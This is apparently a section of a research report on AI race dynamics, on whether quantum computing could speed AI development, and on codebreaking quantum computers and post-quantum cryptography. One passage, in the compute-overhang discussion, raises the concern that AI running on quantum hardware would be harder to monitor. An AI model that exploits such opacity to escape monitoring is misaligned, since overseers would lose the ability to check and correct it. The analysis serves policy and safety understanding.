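In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round.

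The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, and the two shared it if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

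The results did not support either of the preregistered hypotheses. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those with a maximum of 60%, and a test of risk attitudes did not predict players' choices. The findings about competition came from later, exploratory analyses. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round.

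The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This association was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for the player's first choice, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated pattern was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again. A player's position depends on both players' earlier choices, so these figures cannot show that falling behind caused players to choose unsafely.

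Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real races are longer and involve more competitors, and that their game put only the reckless player at risk. The game also had no group that played without a rival, so it could not measure the effect of competition itself. The analysis is also of limited use for judging the models above, because it compares players who are ahead with players who are behind, rather than close races with uneven ones. It therefore neither supports nor contradicts the claim that rivals take more risks when they are nearly level.

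### Is there a prize for coming first?

All these models assume that winning is worth a lot. Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) that this is rarely true. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but this did not give the United States lasting power over other countries, and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers spread similarly. If AI is like them, a country that gets it a year late will lose little more than a year of benefits.

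In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this objection corresponds to low enmity. A lead of 0.1 is enough for full safety when enmity is 0.1, but it leaves an 80% chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5. Gan finds that if a head start mattered half as much, the three companies would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. The objection therefore weakens the case for a dangerous race but does not remove it.

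Alexander makes an exception for AI that can rapidly improve itself, because a short lead could then become permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this may cut corners even if AI turns out to spread widely, as electricity did, and being first brings no lasting advantage.

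### Would both sides rather hold back?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this is a reason not to race for it. A rival that expects to lose everything may start a war to prevent it, the winner may lose control of its AI, and a government that keeps control may gain enough power to threaten democracy at home. If states understand these dangers, each should prefer mutual restraint to a race, even one it might win. They call this a *trust dilemma*, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does too. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

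Suppose each side gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back only if *p* is above two thirds. Even though both sides prefer mutual restraint, each also has to trust the other to hold back.

Some AI executives have described their position in similar terms. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what it would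 do.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each stop for good. If the danger is low compared with the profits, each keeps going whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is high, each wants to stop only if the other stops. They eventually stop if both are rational, know this about each other, and can see immediately whether the other has stopped. But if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can make matters worse when trust is moderate, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

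The trust-dilemma argument also assumes that both sides see the danger. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence may prefer winning to mutual restraint, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma whatever its rival believes. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. With the invented payoffs above, the Chinese government would hold back if it were 70% confident of American restraint but race if it were only 60% confident. News of an American breakthrough could reduce its confidence by that much even if the lag between the two countries stayed the same.

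## Could quantum computers speed up the development of AI?

A quantum computer can affect the lag between AI developers only if it is good at something they need to do. Most AI computing consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary chips do extremely fast. Quantum computers are slow at ordinary arithmetic, so they outperform ordinary chips only on problems where a quantum algorithm needs far fewer steps.

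### Exponential and quadratic speedups

An *exponential speedup* makes an impossibly long calculation feasible. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) expect such speedups in codebreaking and in simulating molecules and materials, which obey the same physics as qubits. Quantum algorithms can also solve some large systems of linear equations exponentially faster, but only if the data meet strict conditions.

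A *quadratic speedup* cuts about *N* steps to about √*N*. The best-known example is Grover's algorithm, which finds one right answer among *N* unsorted possibilities. With a million possibilities, it needs roughly a thousand steps. It requires only a way to check whether an answer is right, so it applies to almost any search. Related algorithms speed up optimisation and estimates based on random sampling.

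Neither kind of speedup suits neural network training well. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. Training measures the network's errors on some data, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect them, adjusts all the parameters slightly, and repeats this many times. Nobody has shown that a quantum computer could do the whole process exponentially faster on ordinary data. Grover's algorithm could search through every possible setting of the parameters, but ordinary training finds a good setting after trying almost none of them. Even a tiny network with 300 one-bit parameters has 2³⁰⁰ settings, and Grover's algorithm would need roughly the square root of that number of steps, or about 10⁴⁵.

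Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues (2020), in *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, gave that name to the goal of replacing the repeated training steps with a single quantum algorithm. None of the methods they surveyed achieved it. Six years later the position is similar. Acampora, Ambainis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence*, a review they updated in December 2026, report that no claimed advantage on ordinary data has survived systematic comparison with well-tuned classical models. ("Classical" here means running on an ordinary computer.)

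### When a quadratic speedup pays off

Suppose a classical computer does *R* steps per second and a quantum computer does *r*. The classical computer needs *N*/*R* seconds for a search of *N* steps, and the quantum computer needs √*N*/*r*. The two are equal when √*N* = *R*/*r*, and at that point each has been running for

*R*/*r*² seconds.

The classical computer is faster on any shorter search. In *Quantum computers will not be that different*, Hoefler and Troyer (2026) assume that a useful quantum computer would take 10 microseconds per logical step, which makes *r* 100,000. They think designs with steps of 10 milliseconds or longer are also possible. One modern AI processor does about 10¹⁴ steps per second, and a cluster of 100,000 does about 10¹⁹.

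| Quantum steps per second | Break-even with one processor | Break-even with the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 317 years | 32 million years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 32 years |
| 10 million | 1 second | 28 hours |

The quantum computer's speed affects the break-even time more than the classical computer's does, because the formula squares the quantum computer's speed. Making the quantum computer ten times faster cuts the break-even time to a hundredth, while making the classical cluster ten times larger only multiplies it by ten.

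The calculation favours the quantum computer by treating a quantum step as equal to a classical one and ignoring the time spent loading data. It favours the classical cluster by allowing only one quantum computer and by assuming that the work divides perfectly among 100,000 processors, though searches usually do divide well. Splitting a Grover search among 1,000 quantum computers makes it only about 32 times faster, but this cuts the break-even time with the cluster from 32 years to 12 days. At Hoefler and Troyer's target price of roughly $20 million each, the 1,000 machines would cost about $20 billion.

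Published analyses with more detailed assumptions are less favourable. Hoefler and colleagues calculated how fast a hypothetical future machine with 10,000 logical qubits could multiply 16-bit numbers. Each multiplication takes 200 logical steps and the machine can run 21 at a time, so it performs about 10,500 per second. An existing graphics processor performs 195 trillion per second, and a purpose-built chip could perform 550 trillion. If each step of the search needs one multiplication, the quantum computer breaks even with a single purpose-built chip after about two months. If each step needs 1,000 multiplications, both machines slow down a thousandfold and the break-even time rises to 158 years. They concluded that quadratic speedups are not enough, and listed many approaches to training AI models among the likely dead ends.

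Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google had reached the same conclusion earlier, in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020). They considered a simple search step that needs only 100 basic logical operations. A quantum computer would take 17 milliseconds to perform it and one classical processor core would take 33 nanoseconds, which gives a break-even time of 2.4 hours. This rises to 100 days against a thousand cores and 280 years against a million. For simulated annealing, a widely used optimisation method, the break-even time is 320 days even against one core.

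Larger speedups would greatly shorten the break-even time. If the classical computer needs the cube of the number of quantum steps, the simple search breaks even with a million cores after 3.4 hours. If it needs the fourth power, the break-even time is 2.3 minutes. Faster error correction would also help. With logical operations 100 times as fast, a quadratic speedup would break even with a thousand cores after 15 minutes on the simple search, but only after 32 days on simulated annealing.

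Estimates for particular problems vary enormously. Two studies looked at satisfiability, which means finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. *Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure* (2024) estimates that the more practical of its quantum algorithms would break even only after running for far longer than the age of the universe. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) puts the break-even time at a few hours for problems with 179 variables, even when the classical solver runs on many processors. But the quantum computer would need about 74 million physical qubits, compared with the one million that Hoefler and Troyer assume for a useful machine.

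### Loading data and reading out answers

AI developers work with huge amounts of data, and quantum computers load data slowly. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that the hypothetical quantum computer they model could load one gigabit per second, a ten-thousandth of what a single AI chip can. A language model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters would take about 27 minutes to load, compared with 0.16 seconds on the chip. Loading also cancels the benefit of Grover's algorithm for searching a database, because searching *N* records takes only √*N* steps but loading them takes *N*.

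Many proposals avoid this problem by assuming quantum random access memory, which could look up many stored entries in superposition. Nobody has built such a memory on a useful scale. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) that the classical processors needed to run it could often solve the original computational problem themselves.

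Getting answers out is also slow. The quantum algorithm for linear equations stores the solution in the weights of a quantum state, and one measurement reveals only a little of it. Reading all *N* numbers in the solution takes at least about *N* runs, which removes the speedup. The algorithm is useful only for finding a few overall properties of the solution, such as a prediction for one new case.

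Precise results are also slow to obtain. Estimating a number to within ε by simple repeated measurement takes about 1/ε² runs, so three decimal places take a million. On a classical computer, a method called backpropagation finds the effect of every parameter on the error with a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Quantum models have no efficient equivalent. If a quantum model had a billion parameters and each needed a million separate runs, one training step would take 10¹⁵ runs, or 317 years at 100,000 runs per second.

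Quantum models can also be hard to train. A quantum model is usually a sequence of quantum operations with adjustable settings, and training has to find which way to adjust them. In many designs, the effect of any adjustment shrinks exponentially as qubits are added, a problem known as a *barren plateau*. If the effect halves with each qubit, it is about one part in a trillion at 40 qubits, and distinguishing it from zero takes about 10²⁴ runs. Acampora and colleagues note that many designs that provably avoid barren plateaus are also easy to simulate on a classical computer, which leaves little reason to run them on a quantum one. Some models are trainable and seem hard to simulate, but researchers don't yet know how useful they are.

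### Classical algorithms that caught up

Some quantum speedups disappeared because someone found a better classical algorithm. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), Kerenidis and Prakash presented a quantum algorithm for recommending products on 29 March 2016. For a shop with *m* customers and *n* products, its running time grew with the logarithm of *mn*, while the best classical algorithms had running times that grew with *m* and *n* themselves. The quantum algorithm looked like an exponential speedup on a commercially valuable task.

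On 10 July 2018, Ewin Tang's *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* eliminated the apparent exponential speedup of a quantum recommendation algorithm. The quantum algorithm relied on storing the data in a particular structure. Tang showed that this structure also lets a classical computer pick entries at random, favoring larger ones, and that a manageable number of picks is enough to make good recommendations. The apparent speedup had come from the assumption about how the data were stored. Researchers soon found similar classical algorithms for several more machine-learning tasks.

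A smaller gap remains between quantum and classical algorithms. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves how large it can be for well-behaved systems of linear equations and several related tasks. The quantum algorithms look up about ρ entries in the data, where ρ² roughly measures how many independent patterns the data contain. In the worst case, a classical algorithm of Tang's kind needs about ρ⁴ lookups. If ρ is 100, the quantum algorithms need about 100 lookups and the classical algorithm needs about 100 million.

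A speedup of this size could be practical, according to the estimates of Babbush and colleagues. But in the hard cases that Chakrabarti and colleagues constructed, a ρ of 100 corresponds to a table of roughly 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, and a modern classical chip can read all 100 million entries in a fraction of a second. The quantum computer first needs the same entries in its quantum memory, and the comparison leaves out the work of loading them. The speedup would be useful only if many calculations used the same stored data.

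### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

These examples raise the question of whether quantum computers can have an exponential advantage on data with no special pattern. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture that would settle much of this question. The start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof on 6 November 2026 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. The company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of a run.

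The theorem is about how many times a computer has to look at a long string of random bits to answer a yes-or-no question about it. A classical computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions. After *T* looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of degree at most 2*T*. For example, the probability might be 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃, where each *x* is 0 or 1.

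In this example, flipping the fourth bit changes the probability by 0.5, more than flipping any other bit does. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial that varies noticeably has at least one influential bit, however long the string is. If they are right, a classical computer could imitate the quantum one. It would read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat this until the remaining bits hardly matter. For most strings, it would estimate the quantum computer's probability of answering yes well, and the number of bits it reads would grow only as a fixed power of *T*.

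The theorem therefore rules out an exponential saving in looks for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, but it still allows large savings that are less than exponential. The proof guarantees an influence of about 1/*d*⁶ for a polynomial of degree *d*, which is only one part in 64 million when *d* is 20.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, objected to a widely shared claim that the proof had ended hope of quantum computers outperforming classical ones. The proof does not affect quantum codebreaking, which depends on a repeating pattern, or quantum simulation of physics and chemistry. Exponential speedups also remain possible on random data when the task is to find an answer rather than decide between yes and no.

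Text and images are far from random, so the theorem does not rule out a quantum advantage in learning from them. It does mean that an exponential advantage of this kind must come from some pattern in the data. The patterns that quantum algorithms are known to exploit, such as exact repetition, are rare in the data AI developers use.

### Recent results in favour of quantum learning

The strongest recent case for quantum machine learning concerns memory. Zhao and colleagues designed a quantum algorithm that processes each data sample as it arrives and then discards it. Each sample causes a small rotation of the quantum state, and these rotations gradually build up the data access that other quantum algorithms assume, without quantum random access memory. Zhao and colleagues proved that for classification and some other tasks, a small quantum computer can match classical machines that have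 exponentially more memory and unlimited time.

They also estimated the savings on real data, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. The quantum algorithm needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, while the classical methods had to store ten thousand to a million times as many numbers. These figures come from calculations and classical simulations, since no existing quantum computer could run the full algorithm. The practical benefit of the savings is limited, because even a million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which fit easily in a phone's memory.

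Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory would take a similar amount of time and might be faster in practice. They expect a few hundred logical qubits to outperform even extremely large classical systems, if one ignores the time it takes to load the data. That could help with an experiment that produces more data than anyone can store. AI developers already store their training data and want faster processing, which this method does not provide.

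*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists problems with good evidence for more than a quadratic speedup in running time. People from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed, so the list does not come from people hostile to quantum computing. It includes codebreaking, physical simulation, linear equations and certain optimisation problems. A few entries are close to machine learning, such as finding a hidden signal in a large, noisy table of numbers, but none is for training neural networks. Such a speedup may still exist, but its absence from the list shows that specialists looking for large speedups did not have a good candidate.

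Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data are quantum. A quantum computer that receives quantum states directly from an experiment can learn some of their properties from exponentially fewer samples than a classical computer that receives only measurements. Acampora and colleagues expect that the earliest successes may come from this kind of learning. It would help physicists and chemists before it helped people who train language models.

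A quantum computer could also save research time. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) gives the example of a problem that a quantum computer solves in an hour. An equally fast classical method may exist, but if a researcher needs a year to find it, the quantum computer still provides the answer almost a year sooner. This benefit shrinks as AI gets better at finding algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, produced the main theorem of Chakrabarti and colleagues.

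### Better chips from simulated materials

Quantum computers are well suited to the indirect route that Sevilla and Moreno raised, designing better classical chips, because simulating a material can require only a short description as input and can run exponentially faster on quantum hardware. Hoefler and Troyer estimate that a chemistry calculation beyond the reach of classical computers would need about 100 logical qubits for computing and 1,000 for memory. At their target price of $1,000 per hour, one calculation would cost tens of thousands of dollars and a whole project between $100,000 and a few million dollars, which a chip manufacturer could easily afford.

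After the simulation, someone would still have to make the material, test it and fit it into a production process. If those stages took most of the years of development, then by Amdahl's law even an instant simulation would save little time.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Acampora and colleagues say the evidence for a general exponential speedup in chemistry is debated, at least for finding a molecule's lowest energy. AI is also making classical simulation more accurate every year, which raises the standard quantum computers have to beat. The two methods can be combined by training a classical AI model on a few very accurate results from a quantum computer. In one test, adding the quantum results improved the model's predictions for some chemical systems but not for others.

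### More computing power or new ideas?

Sevilla and Moreno expected quantum computing to bring a surplus of computing power, or compute overhang, but few new ideas about AI, because quantum algorithms had so far sped up solving problems that were already precisely stated. They knew of no case of quantum computing showing researchers how to state a vague problem precisely, and they considered that difficulty the main obstacle to making AI safe. AI researchers could therefore treat a quantum computer as a black box that runs known methods faster.

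They worried that the surplus computing power could make AI less safe, for instance by allowing brute-force searches for designs that nobody understands. AI running on a quantum computer would also be harder to monitor, because measuring a quantum computation while it runs disturbs it.

The break-even analyses published since then weaken the first half of the argument. At 100,000 steps per second, a month of Grover search covers about 7 × 10²² possibilities, which a cluster doing 10¹⁹ steps per second could check in under two hours. A developer with such a cluster would gain no surplus from the quantum computer. If quantum computers became 100 times faster, a month of quantum search would match more than two years of search on the cluster. A compute overhang in search is therefore more likely to follow a large increase in logical operation speed than the completion of the first fault-tolerant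 machine. Even then, the overhang would help only with the parts of AI development that consist of searching.

The second half has held up better, though Tang's algorithm shows that studying quantum algorithms can produce new methods for classical computers. Sevilla and Moreno allowed for rare cases of this kind. Such a method needs no quantum hardware, so once somebody publishes it, a follower can use it as soon as the leader can. It would affect the lag as a shared tool would, whereas a scarce quantum computer could help only its owner.

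### How AI helps quantum engineers

AI already contributes more to quantum computing than quantum computing contributes to AI. One of AI's main uses in quantum computing is error correction. According to Acampora and colleagues, the most demanding applications need logical error rates of one in ten billion or lower, while the best operations on two physical qubits fail about once in a thousand. To close this gap, a program called a *decoder* has to work out from the error checks which qubits went wrong.

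The decoder also has to be fast. A superconducting quantum computer produces a new round of checks about every microsecond. If the decoder takes two microseconds per round, it is a second behind after two seconds of calculation, and the delay keeps growing. Several neural-network decoders are now more accurate than other leading decoders for the most studied error-correcting scheme, and they have reached the microsecond range. Engineers train them on simulated errors, then use data from the actual machine to adjust them to its particular faults. Such decoders have already been used in experiments where adding physical qubits made logical qubits more reliable.

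AI also helps control the hardware and plan calculations. In one experiment, a learning program used the error checks to keep adjusting a superconducting processor's settings while it ran. Other programs find new error-correcting codes or arrange operations so that qubits move less. Some of them build on AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind developed to play board games. Hardware companies use machine learning to design circuits and inspect chips for defects, but they seldom publish the details, so outsiders can't tell how much time it saves them.

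AI's newest contribution is to theory. GPT-6.1 Sol found Chakrabarti and colleagues' main theorem, and the researchers then used that model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to extend the result to other problems. Even experts found the models' first proofs hard to follow, and the researchers spent much of their effort rewriting them. Hoefler and Troyer expect AI to write most quantum code eventually.

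These improvements could in turn matter for AI, since doubling the speed of logical operations would cut the break-even time with the cluster from 32 years to eight. For now, a lead in AI is more likely to help a company or country build a quantum computer than the other way round.

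## What would a state gain by having a powerful quantum computer first?

An intelligence agency could use an early quantum computer to read messages that its targets thought were secret, while AI developers have little to gain from one. Codebreaking is the use that most clearly rewards being first, because decrypted messages are most valuable while nobody suspects that they have leaked. A country that finds a better battery material, by contrast, can sell it to everyone and still profit. A *codebreaking quantum computer*, called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer in the technical literature, is a fault-tolerant machine large enough to break today's public-key encryption.

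### What a codebreaking computer could read

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met communicate secretly over an open network. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it. In RSA, the best-known system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who found the primes could work out the private key. The primes are easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from the product. In RSA-2048, the product is 2,048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best classical attack would take about 2¹¹² operations. A cluster performing 10¹⁹ operations per second would need about 16 million years.

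In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would make this feasible. It turns factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. For example, dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The sequence repeats every four steps, and ordinary arithmetic can then use that four to find the factors 3 and 5. For a 617-digit number the sequence is far too long to write out, but a quantum computer can make the weights of wrong repeat lengths cancel. Shor's method also works against elliptic-curve encryption, which most websites and phones use.

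Public-key systems are mainly used to agree on temporary keys and to produce digital signatures. A browser and a server agree on a temporary key, which a faster cipher uses to encrypt their conversation. Digital signatures prove who sent a payment order or a software update. A state with a codebreaking quantum computer could recover the temporary keys and forge the signatures. It could not break the faster ciphers directly, because only Grover's quadratic speedup applies to them. Żarski and colleagues estimate that an attack on one common cipher, AES-128, would need about 2⁶⁴ steps in sequence. At a million steps per second, that would take 585,000 years, and a million machines sharing the work would still need 585 years.

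Encrypted messages sent today are at risk because an agency can record them and decrypt them later. If a message sent in 2026 has to stay secret for 25 years and a codebreaking quantum computer starts work in 2040, the message is exposed for the last 11 of those years. In 2024, Krause attributed this strategy of recording messages for later decryption to China and noted that people assume other states do the same. Digital signatures carry less of this risk because nobody can forge them with a quantum computer before one exists.

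The first machine's time would be scarce. If it took a week to break one RSA-2048 key, it could break about 52 a year, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully. Some older systems use the same key for years, and breaking that key would let an agency decrypt everything it had recorded under it. Most web connections now create a fresh key each time, so the machine would have to break a separate key for each recorded conversation.

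A state that built a codebreaking quantum computer three years before its rival would have three years as the only one able to read its archive of old encrypted traffic. After that, the rival could read its own archive just as well. The leader's advantage would also shrink as soon as its targets changed their encryption. Britain hid its wartime success against the German Enigma cipher until the 1970s, and the owner of a codebreaking computer would have a similar reason to stay silent. The most valuable milestone in quantum computing might therefore have no announcement effect. A company that wanted the credit could factor a published 2,048-bit number, and anyone could check the result by multiplying the factors.

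### How large a machine would it take?

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring an RSA-2048 number would take 20 million physical qubits. By 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, had reduced the estimate to fewer than a million. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum published an estimate of under 100,000, and in October Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues estimated 22,593 in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*.

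| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | One error per 1,000 operations, links between neighbours only |
| 2025 | 897,864 | Under a week | The same |
| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit flips |
| October 2026, weaker hardware | About 45,000 | At least 3.14 days | Cat qubits with a bit flip about once an hour |

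The first reduction did not require better hardware. Gidney used improved algorithms and error correction, but he also let the calculation run for longer. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and at most 6.3 million for the 2025 one, so the total work may have changed little. The smaller design is still the bigger threat, because a state could build it sooner and wait a week for each key.

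The 2026 estimates depend more on new hardware. Iceberg Quantum kept the error rate of one in a thousand but used codes that pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. Such codes need links between distant qubits, and these links are hard to build on a flat chip. Żarski and colleagues report significant experimental progress with such codes but say they remain hard to scale up to large processors.

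Most of Pappalardo's co-authors work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds *cat qubits*, superconducting circuits that store a state in an oscillating electromagnetic field. A qubit can undergo a bit flip, which swaps 0 and 1, or a phase flip, which changes the sign of a weight. Putting more energy into a cat qubit's field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the energy. Error correction then has to deal mainly with phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits.

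The figure of 22,593 assumes that a cat qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If it goes only an hour, the machine needs an extra layer of error correction and about twice as many qubits. Doubling the rate of phase flips adds only about 3,000 qubits. The estimate is therefore best read as a target for Alice & Bob's engineers, and it is little guide to how close other types of quantum computer are to breaking RSA. Estimates for breaking elliptic-curve encryption have also fallen. Google published a lower one in March 2026 but withheld its method.

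Existing machines are much smaller. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) found in June that the best had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about 100 logical ones. Żarski and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of September, allow for machines with a few thousand physical qubits. The 2025 design needs about 760 times as many physical qubits as Atom Computing's array, which has 1,180. The cat-qubit design needs only 19 times as many, but Atom Computing's qubits are atoms, which would not have the cat qubits' protection.

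Current machines fall further short in reliability than in size. One run of the cat-qubit design includes more than 700 million of the most demanding logical operations, and an attack takes about ten runs on average. The error-corrected trial by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase used 2,132 operations on pairs of physical qubits.

Gershteyn and Alber put the chance of a codebreaking quantum computer at about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. They gave equal weight to expert surveys, which centre on 2038 to 2040, and a hardware model, which centres on about 2052. Changing the weights moves the 2035 figure between 8% and 24%. Their model assumes that the number of qubits required halves every 4 to 20 years. The number needed to break RSA-2048 halved about every 16 months between 2019 and 2025, which suggests that the forecast dates may be too late, though developers cannot keep reducing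 the number of qubits indefinitely by accepting longer running times.

### How post-quantum cryptography shrinks the prize

Post-quantum cryptography relies on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm can solve efficiently. It runs on ordinary computers, so a state can protect itself from a rival's quantum computer without building one. If the United States or China migrates to the new methods, the other gains less by being first. In the terms of the race models, migration lowers enmity because it reduces the harm from losing. Migration cannot protect traffic that someone has already recorded.

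NIST, the American standards agency, published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. According to Żarski and colleagues, common tools such as OpenSSL and Java now support post-quantum methods. They conclude that organisations can switch key exchange now with few drawbacks, but that signatures and small devices with slow radio links remain difficult. Switching key exchange first makes sense because it protects recorded traffic from later decryption.

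The move to post-quantum cryptography is uneven. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that over half of its human traffic already used post-quantum key exchange. Adoption was fast because a few companies control most browsers and servers. But Willrich wrote in June 2026 that the NIST standards were not yet in wide use, and Gershteyn and Alber found that none of the twenty largest cryptocurrencies was fully post-quantum. They also estimate that about 2.3 million bitcoins, 12% of the supply, sit in dormant accounts whose owners can never move them to safety, so these coins would remain a target even if everyone else migrated on time.

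The second of President Trump's June 2026 orders sets deadlines for American agencies to switch to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the most important systems must switch key exchange by 2030 and signatures by 2031, and that agencies have until 2035 to finish. Gershteyn and Alber forecast about a one-in-six chance that a codebreaking computer will exist by then. New equipment for military and intelligence systems must support the new methods earlier, from 1 January 2027. China began searching for its own post-quantum algorithms in February 2025, so its standards are probably further from completion.

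The new methods could also fail. Nobody has proved them secure, and researchers have broken several candidates with ordinary computers, including SIKE in 2022. In July 2026 the designers of HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation, withdrew it after a published attack. Żarski and colleagues therefore recommend building systems that can switch algorithms easily.

### The AI findings of December 2026

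On 2 December 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, but said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their migration immediately. In its guidance, according to Matishak and Martin, the NSA told operators to remove several methods that it does not approve for government use, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

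Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also called for faster migration. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince suggested calling the new standards "post-AI" and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too recommended switching quickly.

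Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail on 5 December. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reports that each company had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards. But a few days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which two of the three NIST standards use. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

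These discoveries could reduce the value of a quantum computer. If AI finds a practical attack on RSA that runs on ordinary chips, a rival can get the same intelligence without quantum hardware. If the warnings make organisations migrate sooner, a quantum computer will be able to decrypt less when it arrives. A serious weakness in lattice-based cryptography would increase its value, because organisations would have to migrate again.

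The NSA's advisory is also a small example of an announcement effect, since it is a dated decision that cites the news. But part of the urgency would have been there anyway. Otto (2026) points out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the January deadline was already approaching. The NSA had also announced post-quantum measures on 1 October, before the AI companies' disclosures became public.

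### Do governments cite their rivals?

American officials usually refer to foreign rivals without naming them. The first June order cites foreign competition but names no country. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ushers in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, goes slightly further by warning of "adversarial countries that would use quantum to undermine" American security.

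The order gives no date for the research computer it calls for. Its only 2028 deadline requires the military to put new quantum sensors into use by 30 September. The goal of a computer by 2028 comes from officials. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (2026) quotes the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, promising error-corrected quantum computing "during this administration", which ends in January 2029. The same article describes the planned machine as cryptographically relevant, although the order mentions scientific discovery and does not specify one large enough for codebreaking. A foreign government that read only the news coverage could easily overestimate the plan.

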